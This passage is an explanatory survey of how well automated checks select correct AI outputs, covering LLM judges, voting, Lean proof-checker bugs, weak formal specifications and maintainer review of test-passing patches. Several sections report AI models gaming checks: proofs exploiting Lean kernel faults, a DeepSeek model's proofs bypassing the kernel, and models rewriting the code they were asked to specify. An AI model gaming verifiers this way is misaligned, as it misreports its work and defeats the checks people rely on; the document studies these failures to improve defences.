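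Both patterns appeared in artificial tasks. In a toy language of six instructions, a simple scoring model rated programs by which instructions they contained, without running them. The true score of the programs it chose peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, while selection by running the programs reached 0.83. In a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs, the true score of the simple model's choices levelled off without a significant decline, and that of a stronger scoring model's choices was still improving at 4,096 candidates. Even the stronger model fell further and further behind a perfect oracle.

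Reddy M and Karmakar also tested more recent language models, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 32 to 48 programs per problem for a set of MBPP and HumanEval problems. Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the programs without running them, and the researchers graded the judges' choices with the benchmarks' own tests. The table compares the judges' choices on MBPP with choices made by running the tests, which count as 100%.

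| Judge | Best of 2 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 82% |

The drop is statistically significant for Haiku but not for Sonnet. A falling percentage means the judge captured a smaller share of the improvement the extra candidates made possible, though its choices may still have improved in absolute terms. The experiment was small, with 60 informative problems on MBPP and 18 on HumanEval. The original tests also accept some wrong programs, so a judge that correctly rejected one of these would lose credit.

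On 13% of the informative problems, the Haiku judge gave a score of at least 0.8 to a program that scored 0.2 or less on the tests, even though nobody had asked the generator to mislead the judge. Best-of-N is likely to find such programs if it samples enough candidates.

### Stopping at a threshold

A program can also turn scores into pass/fail verdicts by setting a threshold, then return the first candidate that reaches it, a method called rejection sampling. Each threshold has a true acceptance rate t and a false acceptance rate f, and plotting t against f for every threshold gives the oracle's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The strictest thresholds are near the origin, where the oracle accepts almost nothing.

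In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that on a single question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the solve rate and this curve. If higher-scoring candidates are always at least as likely to be correct, the curve is concave (it never bends upwards), and more samples never make best-of-N worse. The invented oracle above does not meet this condition in its top band.

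With a concave curve, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. For example, with a perfect oracle and a solve rate of 20%, drawing until the oracle accepts takes five samples on average and always gives a correct answer. Best-of-5 is right only 67% of the time, because none of the five candidates is correct in the remaining cases. Rejection sampling does better because it stops as soon as a sample is accepted and can continue past five if none has been.

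The two methods have the same ceiling, however:

odds that the chosen answer is correct, at the limit = p/(1 − p) × slope of the ROC curve at the origin

This is the earlier odds formula with t/f measured at the strictest thresholds. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%.

Results with a few samples are a poor guide to that ceiling. Early gains depend on how well the oracle rejects the worst candidates, while the ceiling depends on how well it ranks the best ones, and an oracle can do one well and the other badly. Dorner and colleagues prove that any set of early best-of-N results is compatible, to within an arbitrarily small error, with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. If the curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still stop improving immediately or rise to 100%.

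The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models both to generate answers and to judge them. The judges reasoned about each answer, then scored it from 0 to 10. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged equally well at low sample counts, and the larger model did better only as the number of samples grew. A developer who compared them using only a few samples would have seen no reason to pay for the larger one. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling initially did better than best-of-N, but best-of-N caught up with more samples.

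Rejection sampling needs an unpredictable number of samples, and drawing them one at a time is slow. If the candidates already exist, stopping early saves no sampling. Iyengar studied this case on SWE-Bench Verified, with two or more patches per issue, and found that choosing the patch with the highest score beat every threshold tested.

A threshold also has to suit the generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its 8B version. With the same threshold for both, the larger model's mistakes passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A test suite has no threshold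 to adjust, so the similar problem found with HumanEval's tests is harder to fix.

### Scoring unfinished solutions

So far, the oracle has scored finished answers, but it can also guide generation. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the oracle scores the partial solutions, and only the best ones continue. This should reduce the computation used on solutions that have already gone wrong.

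Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared oracle-guided beam search with plain sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. One type of oracle estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in a correct answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. On GSM8K, search with the step-judging oracle led plain sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one finished solution. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the chance-estimating oracle lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

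In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with that oracle, the oracle at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Plain sampling discards nothing until the end. The loss was greatest on the hardest problems, where search ought to be most useful. For one generator on MATH, search with 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest level and 24 on the hardest. The gap on the hardest level grew to 33 points when the training data contained no problems that difficult.

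Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which favours plain sampling because its solutions are more varied. Search might do better if the methods were compared on the one answer a program must finally choose. However, the methods were matched by number of finished solutions, which favours search. It wrote eight candidate steps for each step it kept, so its early lead also took more computing.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* explains how small errors can compound in this kind of search. If an oracle keeps a promising solution 95% of the time at each step, that solution has only a 36% chance of remaining after 20 steps. The paper proposes an algorithm that sometimes backtracks, and proves that it is more robust to the oracle's errors.

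### Asking more judges

One remedy for a judge's mistakes is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. The argument for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Language-model judges make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors, assumed equal for every pair. It gives 2.2 for nine judges if r is 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

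More judges can also make the result worse. Write t₁ and f₁ for the acceptance rates of one judge, and tₖ and fₖ for those of a majority of k judges. Iyengar proves that the majority lowers the accuracy ceiling if

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁

that is, if voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. A majority amplifies whatever most judges already believe, including their shared mistakes.

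In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and each judge accepts these with probability 75% and other wrong answers with probability 5%. Judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the rest. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts all the convincing ones, or 60%. The true acceptance rate stays at 90%, so on a task with a solve rate of 40%, the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. If each judge instead accepts any given correct answer with probability 60%, a very large panel accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in false acceptances.

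Iyengar tested which case applies in practice using published verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| True acceptance rate | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Tasks where the ceiling changed | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
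| Success rate, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further judgments mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA's science questions, fewer judges made the same error, and the majority vote corrected many of the errors. The gain there grew from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 4.8 points with 64.

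A developer who forecasts this gain from the judges' average error rates can overestimate it. On GPQA, such a forecast predicted 10 points with 64 candidates, twice the actual gain. As with the software patches, the averages didn't reflect how much error rates varied with difficulty. The budget also affects whether it is better to use a call on another judge or another candidate.

### Weighting many weak oracles

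Judges and reward models differ in quality, so a plain majority may give too much weight to poor ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, found that the success rates of individual oracles differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. With full access to the correct answers, they could choose weights that beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Their method, Weaver, tries to find good weights with almost no labelled answers:

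1. Up to 33 reward models and judges score every candidate.
2. The program converts the scores to accept or reject votes and drops the least reliable oracles.
3. It estimates the error rates of the others from how often they agree. If two oracles err independently, both accept a candidate with probability pt₁t₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂, where the subscripts now refer to the two oracles. Each pair of oracles adds equations like this one, and the program looks for the rates that fit them best. The labels are needed only to estimate p, and 1% of the questions is enough for that.
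4. Bayes' rule combines the votes into a probability that each candidate is correct, and the program returns the most probable one.

The table gives their results with 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. MMLU Pro is a broad test of academic knowledge. The average includes a fourth benchmark, MMLU College.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro | Average of four |
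|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this as o3-mini-level accuracy. O3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 86.7% with a single attempt. Weaver closed 82% of the average gap between first-sample accuracy and coverage. It needs more than 30 verifier calls per candidate, or thousands per question, but a small model trained to imitate its scores kept about 98% of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. Weaver did less well on a harder set of competition problems, where few candidates were correct.

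The third step assumes that oracles err independently, given whether the answer is right. When oracles share a mistake, the method can treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added oracles, which they attributed to shared biases on hard questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from its panel. The findings are compatible, because weighting can limit the harm from poor oracles but cannot correct an error that every oracle makes.

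Iyengar later applied the published Weaver scores to candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring candidate was correct for 86% of problems with 4 candidates and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, choosing by Weaver score got about 43% right, compared with 46% to 49% for selection with a single judge call.

This is far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions and a slightly older generator, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the smaller Diamond set. The gap may also be due to Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, which they told apart by the ratio of correct to incorrect candidates. Nobody knows that ratio for a new question, so any gain from this step would not carry over to practical use.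 The two studies' results agree well on MATH-500, but the method's advantage on GPQA is uncertain.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Much of the optimism about repeated sampling rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is true of some problems that have an exact check. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors by multiplying them. A language model that judges a solution by reading it has no exact procedure to follow, so experiments have to measure whether checking is easier for it than solving.

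Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured the gap between recognising a correct fact and producing it. They trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, and they retained the ability to recognise it for longer when training moved on to other facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real data, including old share prices and basketball scores. When the facts were neither very obscure nor very well documented, these models could often tell a true figure from a false one without being able to recall it.

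But when Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models switched to giving the new answer and still accepted the old one. A judge with this problem would accept both answers, so it couldn't choose between them.

Comparing generation accuracy with judging accuracy can also mislead, because guessing gets a yes/no question right half the time. Suppose a generator solves a task 1% of the time, and a judge classifies both correct and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. By the odds formula, about 92% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, even though checking looks far easier than generating.

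On MATH-500, the judges were only somewhat better at checking answers than the generator was at solving problems. Of the 50,000 candidates, 78% were correct. A single judge call accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so it classified 83% of all candidates correctly, compared with 78% for accepting every candidate. Selection with the judges raised accuracy only to about 81%.

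Weaver's 93% on the same benchmark shows that the solutions contained far more evidence of correctness than a judge's single verdict captured. Those judges are older open models, and the comparison of Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 suggests that better judges lose less as the number of candidates grows. However, that comparison used short programs, most of which were correct, and stopped at 32 candidates. On tasks with a solve rate of 1%, a judge would need a t/f ratio of 99 for even half of its accepted answers to be correct, and the MATH-500 judges had a ratio of 1.8.

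## Proof checkers: incident reports and tests of formal specifications

A proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so a program that samples until a proof passes is much less likely to keep a wrong one than if a language model judged the answers. But the checker can check only proofs written in a formal language, where every statement and step has an exact meaning.

### What a proof checker establishes

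Checking a proof in Lean takes four steps:

1. A person or a model writes the claim as a formal statement.
2. The generator writes a proof, usually as a list of commands such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction".
3. Lean's front end carries out the commands and builds a complete proof, with every step spelled out.
4. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules of the logic and that the proof ends in the formal statement.

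Mistakes in the second and third steps usually do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished proof however it was produced. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *The State of Lean* that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and check it independently. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a fault.

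In the 2024 experiment by Brown and colleagues, Lean checked 1.3 million proofs per model, and nobody had to read them. A checker for that many samples has to be almost perfect. If a model proves a statement once in 10,000 attempts, a checker that accepted one in 10,000 wrong proofs would make about half of the accepted proofs wrong.

By June 2026, more than 9,000 GitHub projects depended on Lean, and its industrial users included AWS, Google and Microsoft. An accepted proof can still mislead users if the checker has a fault, if the submission changed a definition or added an assumption, or if the formal statement differs from the intended claim.

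### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the file.

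In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes de Moura's account of the bug. Before checking certain complicated definitions, the kernel translates them into simpler internal ones. In some cases the translation dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part. An invalid expression there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

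The fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger it, because the front end checks the part that the kernel missed. The file had to bypass the front end by using metaprogramming, which means code that runs while Lean processes a file.

Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the older version had an unrelated fault that let it accept the invalid expression the kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had fixed this fault a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

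On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour. De Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening", and gave as the reason that AI systems are so good at exploiting these faults (Openwall, 2026).

### Are kernel faults rare and quickly repaired?

One reply to the Collatz case is that kernel faults are rare and developers repair them quickly. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the case, mentions that people have found faults similar to Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

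But between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the Lean team released repairs for eight faults, in the kernel and the software around it, that could have made Lean accept a false proof. AI helped to find several of them. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found three more with the company's internal models, according to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026).

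Independent kernels caught some of the false proofs. The table combines the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026) on the Collatz fault and the three faults Selsam reported.

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Did nanoda accept the false proof too? |
|---|---|
| Part of a definition escaped checking (the Collatz case) | The older version did, through a separate fault |
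| The result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | No |
| The kernel let an ill-formed expression through instead of rejecting it | Yes |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | No |

Running a second kernel therefore helps, but the two kernels' errors aren't fully independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because its developers had ported that part of the code from the official kernel, but the Lean team believes lean4lean does not share the fault in the table's third row.

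Proofs seem to trigger a checker's faults only rarely unless someone designed them to. All three of Selsam's faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly when proofs come from an untrusted source, such as a language model. The false acceptance rate may be practically zero for a model that tries to prove the statement and much higher for one that has learned to look for faults.

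The repairs were quick, and anyone can recheck a formal proof with a repaired kernel. A false proof that passed before the repair would then fail. Rechecking helps less if a program has already acted on the first result, for instance by installing the software that the proof was about.

A proof that relies on running compiled code depends on that code as well as on the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) traces the error to a function that extracts pieces of text, and explains that the kernel was sound. The notes for the next version of Lean list a fix to the same function, whose compiled code did not match its logical definition.

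### Submissions that change the problem

A proof can also pass a kernel that has no bugs by proving a statement other than the intended one. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition. The ordinary tools report no error, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". A submission can also add its own axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from that.

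Rute also discusses proofs from a DeepSeek model that exploited a bug in Lean, which reported no error even though the theorem had never reached the kernel. The proofs used only everyday commands. Rute suggests that a model in training can find such a bug without anyone planning it, by trying millions of things, and then learn to repeat whatever worked. Rerunning the kernel on the exported file would not have caught this, because the standard tool for doing so did not check whether the file contained the theorem.

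SafeVerify, a tool by the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager, compares a submission with a trusted reference file that contains the statement with its proof left blank. It first runs the submission's definitions and proofs through the kernel again. It then checks that every theorem in the reference file also appears in the submission with the same formal statement, and that the proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. The example with the redefined plus sign fails because its formal statement is about multiplication, even though it looks the same on the screen.

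In 2025, Rute proposed that Lean adopt an official tool of this kind. By July 2026, the Lean team was recommending one called Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator runs the submission in an isolated environment, exports the result as plain data, and compares it with a trusted file. This keeps the submission's code away from the program that decides whether to accept it. Comparator protected users against the fault that Hulin found, but not against the Collatz fault, which survived the export. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), one more fault affected Comparator's users, and also running an external kernel such as nanoda protects against it.

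These comparisons take computing time. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argued that a full recheck suits high-profile results but takes too long to run at every step of training a model.

The comparisons also work only if the reference file leaves nothing important for the submission to define. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns a prime number larger than its input, and to prove that it does. Niels Voss pointed out in the same discussion that a student could get Lean to accept a function that loops forever and so never returns a wrong number. GasStationManager banned several Lean keywords to block this kind of submission, and called the ban a hack.

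Models make similar changes in other verification tasks. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 formal descriptions of Java methods. Language models wrote most of the descriptions, and all of them had passed a verifier. In 840 cases (5.6%), the model had also changed the code it was supposed to describe. In most of these, it had rewritten the method body, so the verifier had checked a different program. Comparing the file with the original easily catches this.

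### Proofs about nearly empty specifications

For a program, the formal statement is a specification. Its precondition defines which inputs are allowed, and its postcondition defines what must be true of the result. A verifier tries to prove that every allowed input produces a result that meets the postcondition.

A repaired kernel does not help if the specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. For the list 5, 3, 7 the answer should be 7, but the proof that the function meets the postcondition is valid, so every correct kernel will accept it.

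Vempaty and colleagues divide "verified" into three layers, which they measure separately:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the program's postcondition refer to a specification in a separate file?
3. Does the specification capture what the task asked for?

They measured the first two layers on an existing method that has a model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translates them into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each task.

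| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

A probable reason for the low figures is that the worked example in the method's prompt has no postcondition. It has example tests instead, which Dafny assumes rather than proves. For most of these programs, the verifier proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the answers are right.

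The second layer is only a rough guide to quality. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a program can have a good postcondition without referring to a separate file, and that a program can refer to a separate specification that is always true. The figures for programs with no postcondition are stronger evidence, since the checker has nothing to prove about those programs' results.

In their tests, this verification filtered out few wrong programs. Of the 1,640 HumanEval attempts, 370 failed the larger HumanEval+ test suite. The verifier had accepted 1,625 attempts, so it accepted at least 355 of the 370 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 96% or more. More than a fifth of the programs it accepted were wrong. The verifier was much worse than HumanEval's own weak unit tests at checking whether programs did what the tasks asked for.

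Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system that rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the separate specification. They used it to write Rust programs and ran hidden tests on the fully verified ones.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

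Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the hidden tests, or in the software that runs the tests. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

A program can also be correct even if its specification is poor. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then applied stricter checks, one of which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (41%) passed. For the others, the tests are the main evidence that the program works, and the proof is weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests.

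If the generator also writes the specification, repeated sampling can make weak specifications more common among accepted programs than among all attempts. Suppose 10% of attempts have no postcondition and always pass. The other 90% have an exact specification, and 5% of those come with a correct program and a complete proof. Attempts that pass with an exact specification are then 4.5% of the total, so 69% of the accepted programs have no postcondition. On a harder task the share is even higher, because fewer of the attempts with an exact specification pass.

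This does not happen if somebody fixes the statement in advance, as in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. A mistake in a fixed statement affects every proof of it, but the statement needs only one careful reading, however many candidate proofs are sampled.

### Specifications that follow the wrong program

A model could instead write a specification for a program that already exists, and a verifier could then check whether the program meets it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. They gave the model the task description and the program without saying whether the program was correct, and the model wrote a specification. The verifier Frama-C then had 30 seconds to prove that the program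 met the specification.

A good specification should accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. The first two columns below come from the counts that Wang and colleagues report, with an invalid specification counted as a rejection. The last two are calculated from the first two using the odds formula.

| Model that wrote the specification | Correct programs accepted (t) | Wrong programs accepted (f) | t/f | Accepted programs that are correct, if half of all candidates are |
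|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.6 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.0 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 6.9 | 87% |

Because the verifier also rejected most of the correct programs, a low false acceptance rate does not mean that most accepted programs are correct. On a task with a solve rate of 10%, fewer than half of the accepted programs would be correct, even with GPT-5.5 writing the specifications. The rates also depend heavily on the program. For programs with nested loops, the verifier used GPT-5.5's specifications and accepted none of the wrong programs and only 5 of the 172 correct ones.

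Wang and colleagues ran test cases to find out why wrong programs had passed. Some specifications were too weak to expose the error. More often, the specification described what the faulty program did instead of what the task asked for, as happened with 27 of the 33 wrong programs that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications. Programs and model-written tests can share mistakes in a similar way, but here the model can copy the mistake directly from the code it is given.

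Letting the model revise its specification after seeing the verifier's response gave mixed results. For GPT-5.5, three rounds of revision raised the number of correct programs with a successful proof from 110 to 166. On wrong programs, the number of specifications that exposed the error fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A proof can fail because the specification is wrong or because the program is wrong, and the model has to decide which. If the program is wrong, it is a mistake to revise the specification until the proof succeeds.

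HoarePrompt, which uses no formal proofs, did better. It has a model describe in ordinary language what is true at each point of a program and then judge whether the program is correct. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of wrong ones in a subset of 557, a t/f ratio of about 14, but it used over four times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt the specifications, and current models are stronger. Still, the result shows that a perfect proof checker with an unreliable specification can be a worse oracle than a good language-model judge.

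### Scoring a specification by what it rejects

A program can pass a verifier whether its specification is strong or empty, so researchers measure the specification's strength in other ways. One is the mutation score. A tool makes many altered versions of a correct program, called mutants, each with a small change such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". The score is the fraction of mutants that the verifier rejects.

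Misu and colleagues give the example of a Java method that switches a letter between upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a postcondition for it that covers only lower-case letters and requires only that the result be a capital letter, so it would allow the method to turn "a" into "Q". The verifier accepted this specification, which had a mutation score of 0.36, as well as an empty one that scored 0.09 and an exact one that scored 0.94.

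The empty specification should have scored 0, but it scored higher because the score counts any verification failure as a detection, and the verifier failed to prove an unrelated safety check in some mutants. The exact specification could not reach 1 because two of the 33 mutants behave exactly like the original. In a sample of specifications that Misu and colleagues examined, only 27% of detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, and the rest were timeouts and other failures. Even so, the scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of how complete the specifications were.

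Spec-Harness, the alternative that Misu and colleagues propose, tests a specification without using the program. It gives the verifier a fixed input with the correct output, which the specification should accept. It then changes the output, for example by adding 1, which the specification should reject. Similar checks on valid and invalid inputs show whether the precondition is too strict or too loose. A developer can then see which part of the specification needs work.

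They applied Spec-Harness to the 14,936 specifications that had passed the verifier, except two that it could not score. They called a postcondition adequate if it passed at least three-quarters of the checks with correct outputs and at least three-quarters of those with wrong outputs. Of the specifications, 35.6% had an adequate postcondition and 22.7% had no postcondition at all. Two human raters agreed with the tool's result on 67 of 100 specifications, so the exact share with adequate postconditions is uncertain.

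The most extreme result came from Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model. Houdini fills templates with a method's variables to generate many possible conditions, then runs the verifier repeatedly and removes every condition that it disproves. Its specifications passed the verifier for 94% of the methods in one benchmark, more than those of any language model, but only 2% of the methods got an adequate one. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory preconditions that together exclude every input. Any postcondition then holds because there are no cases to check. Selection by a verifier alone can therefore produce inadequate specifications even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

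Language models also write weak conditions for intermediate points in a program. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked models to add these conditions to correct programs, such as a check that a list is sorted before the next step begins. The conditions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.90 for valid syntax, 0.63 for holding when the correct program ran, and only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. This is an older model, and training on conditions that had rejected mutants improved the scores considerably.

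Coding agents write better specifications if they can see the Spec-Harness scores while they work. Misu and colleagues gave three agents ten tool calls per method, with and without access to the scores, and graded the results on separate examples. With the scores, Codex wrote an adequate and verified specification for 75% of methods on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on a harder one, up from 25%. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

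Spec-Harness takes its correct outputs from a working reference program, and mutation scores also need a correct program to alter. New software has no such program, so somebody has to supply trusted examples or read the specification and decide whether it describes the right behaviour.

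## Human review of outputs that passed an automated check

Several teams have asked software maintainers, engineers and mathematicians to read outputs that had passed an automated check. OpenAI has also had engineers read the tests to find out which ones reject good code or accept bad code.

### Would maintainers accept patches that pass the tests?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's hidden tests, and METR used the other 31 only to check whether the tests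 reject good patches.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told who or what had written them. They either accepted a patch or requested changes. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR treats that 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

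METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. The two gaps imply a slightly lower figure. They are consistent with an average model that passes the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfies a maintainer on about 23%, which means that maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches. This acceptance rate is 58% of the rate for human patches, which leaves 42% of the passing patches below the human standard.

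### Wrong function, damage to other code and poor quality

Maintainers who requested changes gave their main reason, which was that the patch did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are errors of correctness, so the 42% is an error share only if the user wants a patch that a project would merge.

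All three kinds of fault occurred, and the mix changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

Small complaints about style explain only part of the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. If a rating above 80% counts as good enough, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. Roughly 60% of the AI patches that passed the automated check met that standard, compared with about 85% of the human patches.

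An earlier, much smaller review separates the faults more clearly. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), METR staff read 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two other projects. Four had passed the tests that the projects' developers wrote, but none of those four was ready to merge.

| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing core function | 25% | 100% |
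| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Four patches are too few for reliable percentages, and both projects have unusually high standards. But the pattern makes sense, because passing the tests was good evidence that the code worked and almost no evidence about anything else. The staff estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. A programmer who plans to finish the patch by hand loses much less by accepting one of these than by accepting one that breaks the program.

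In the 2026 study, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Otherwise they would probably have rejected more patches.

### One attempt and no feedback

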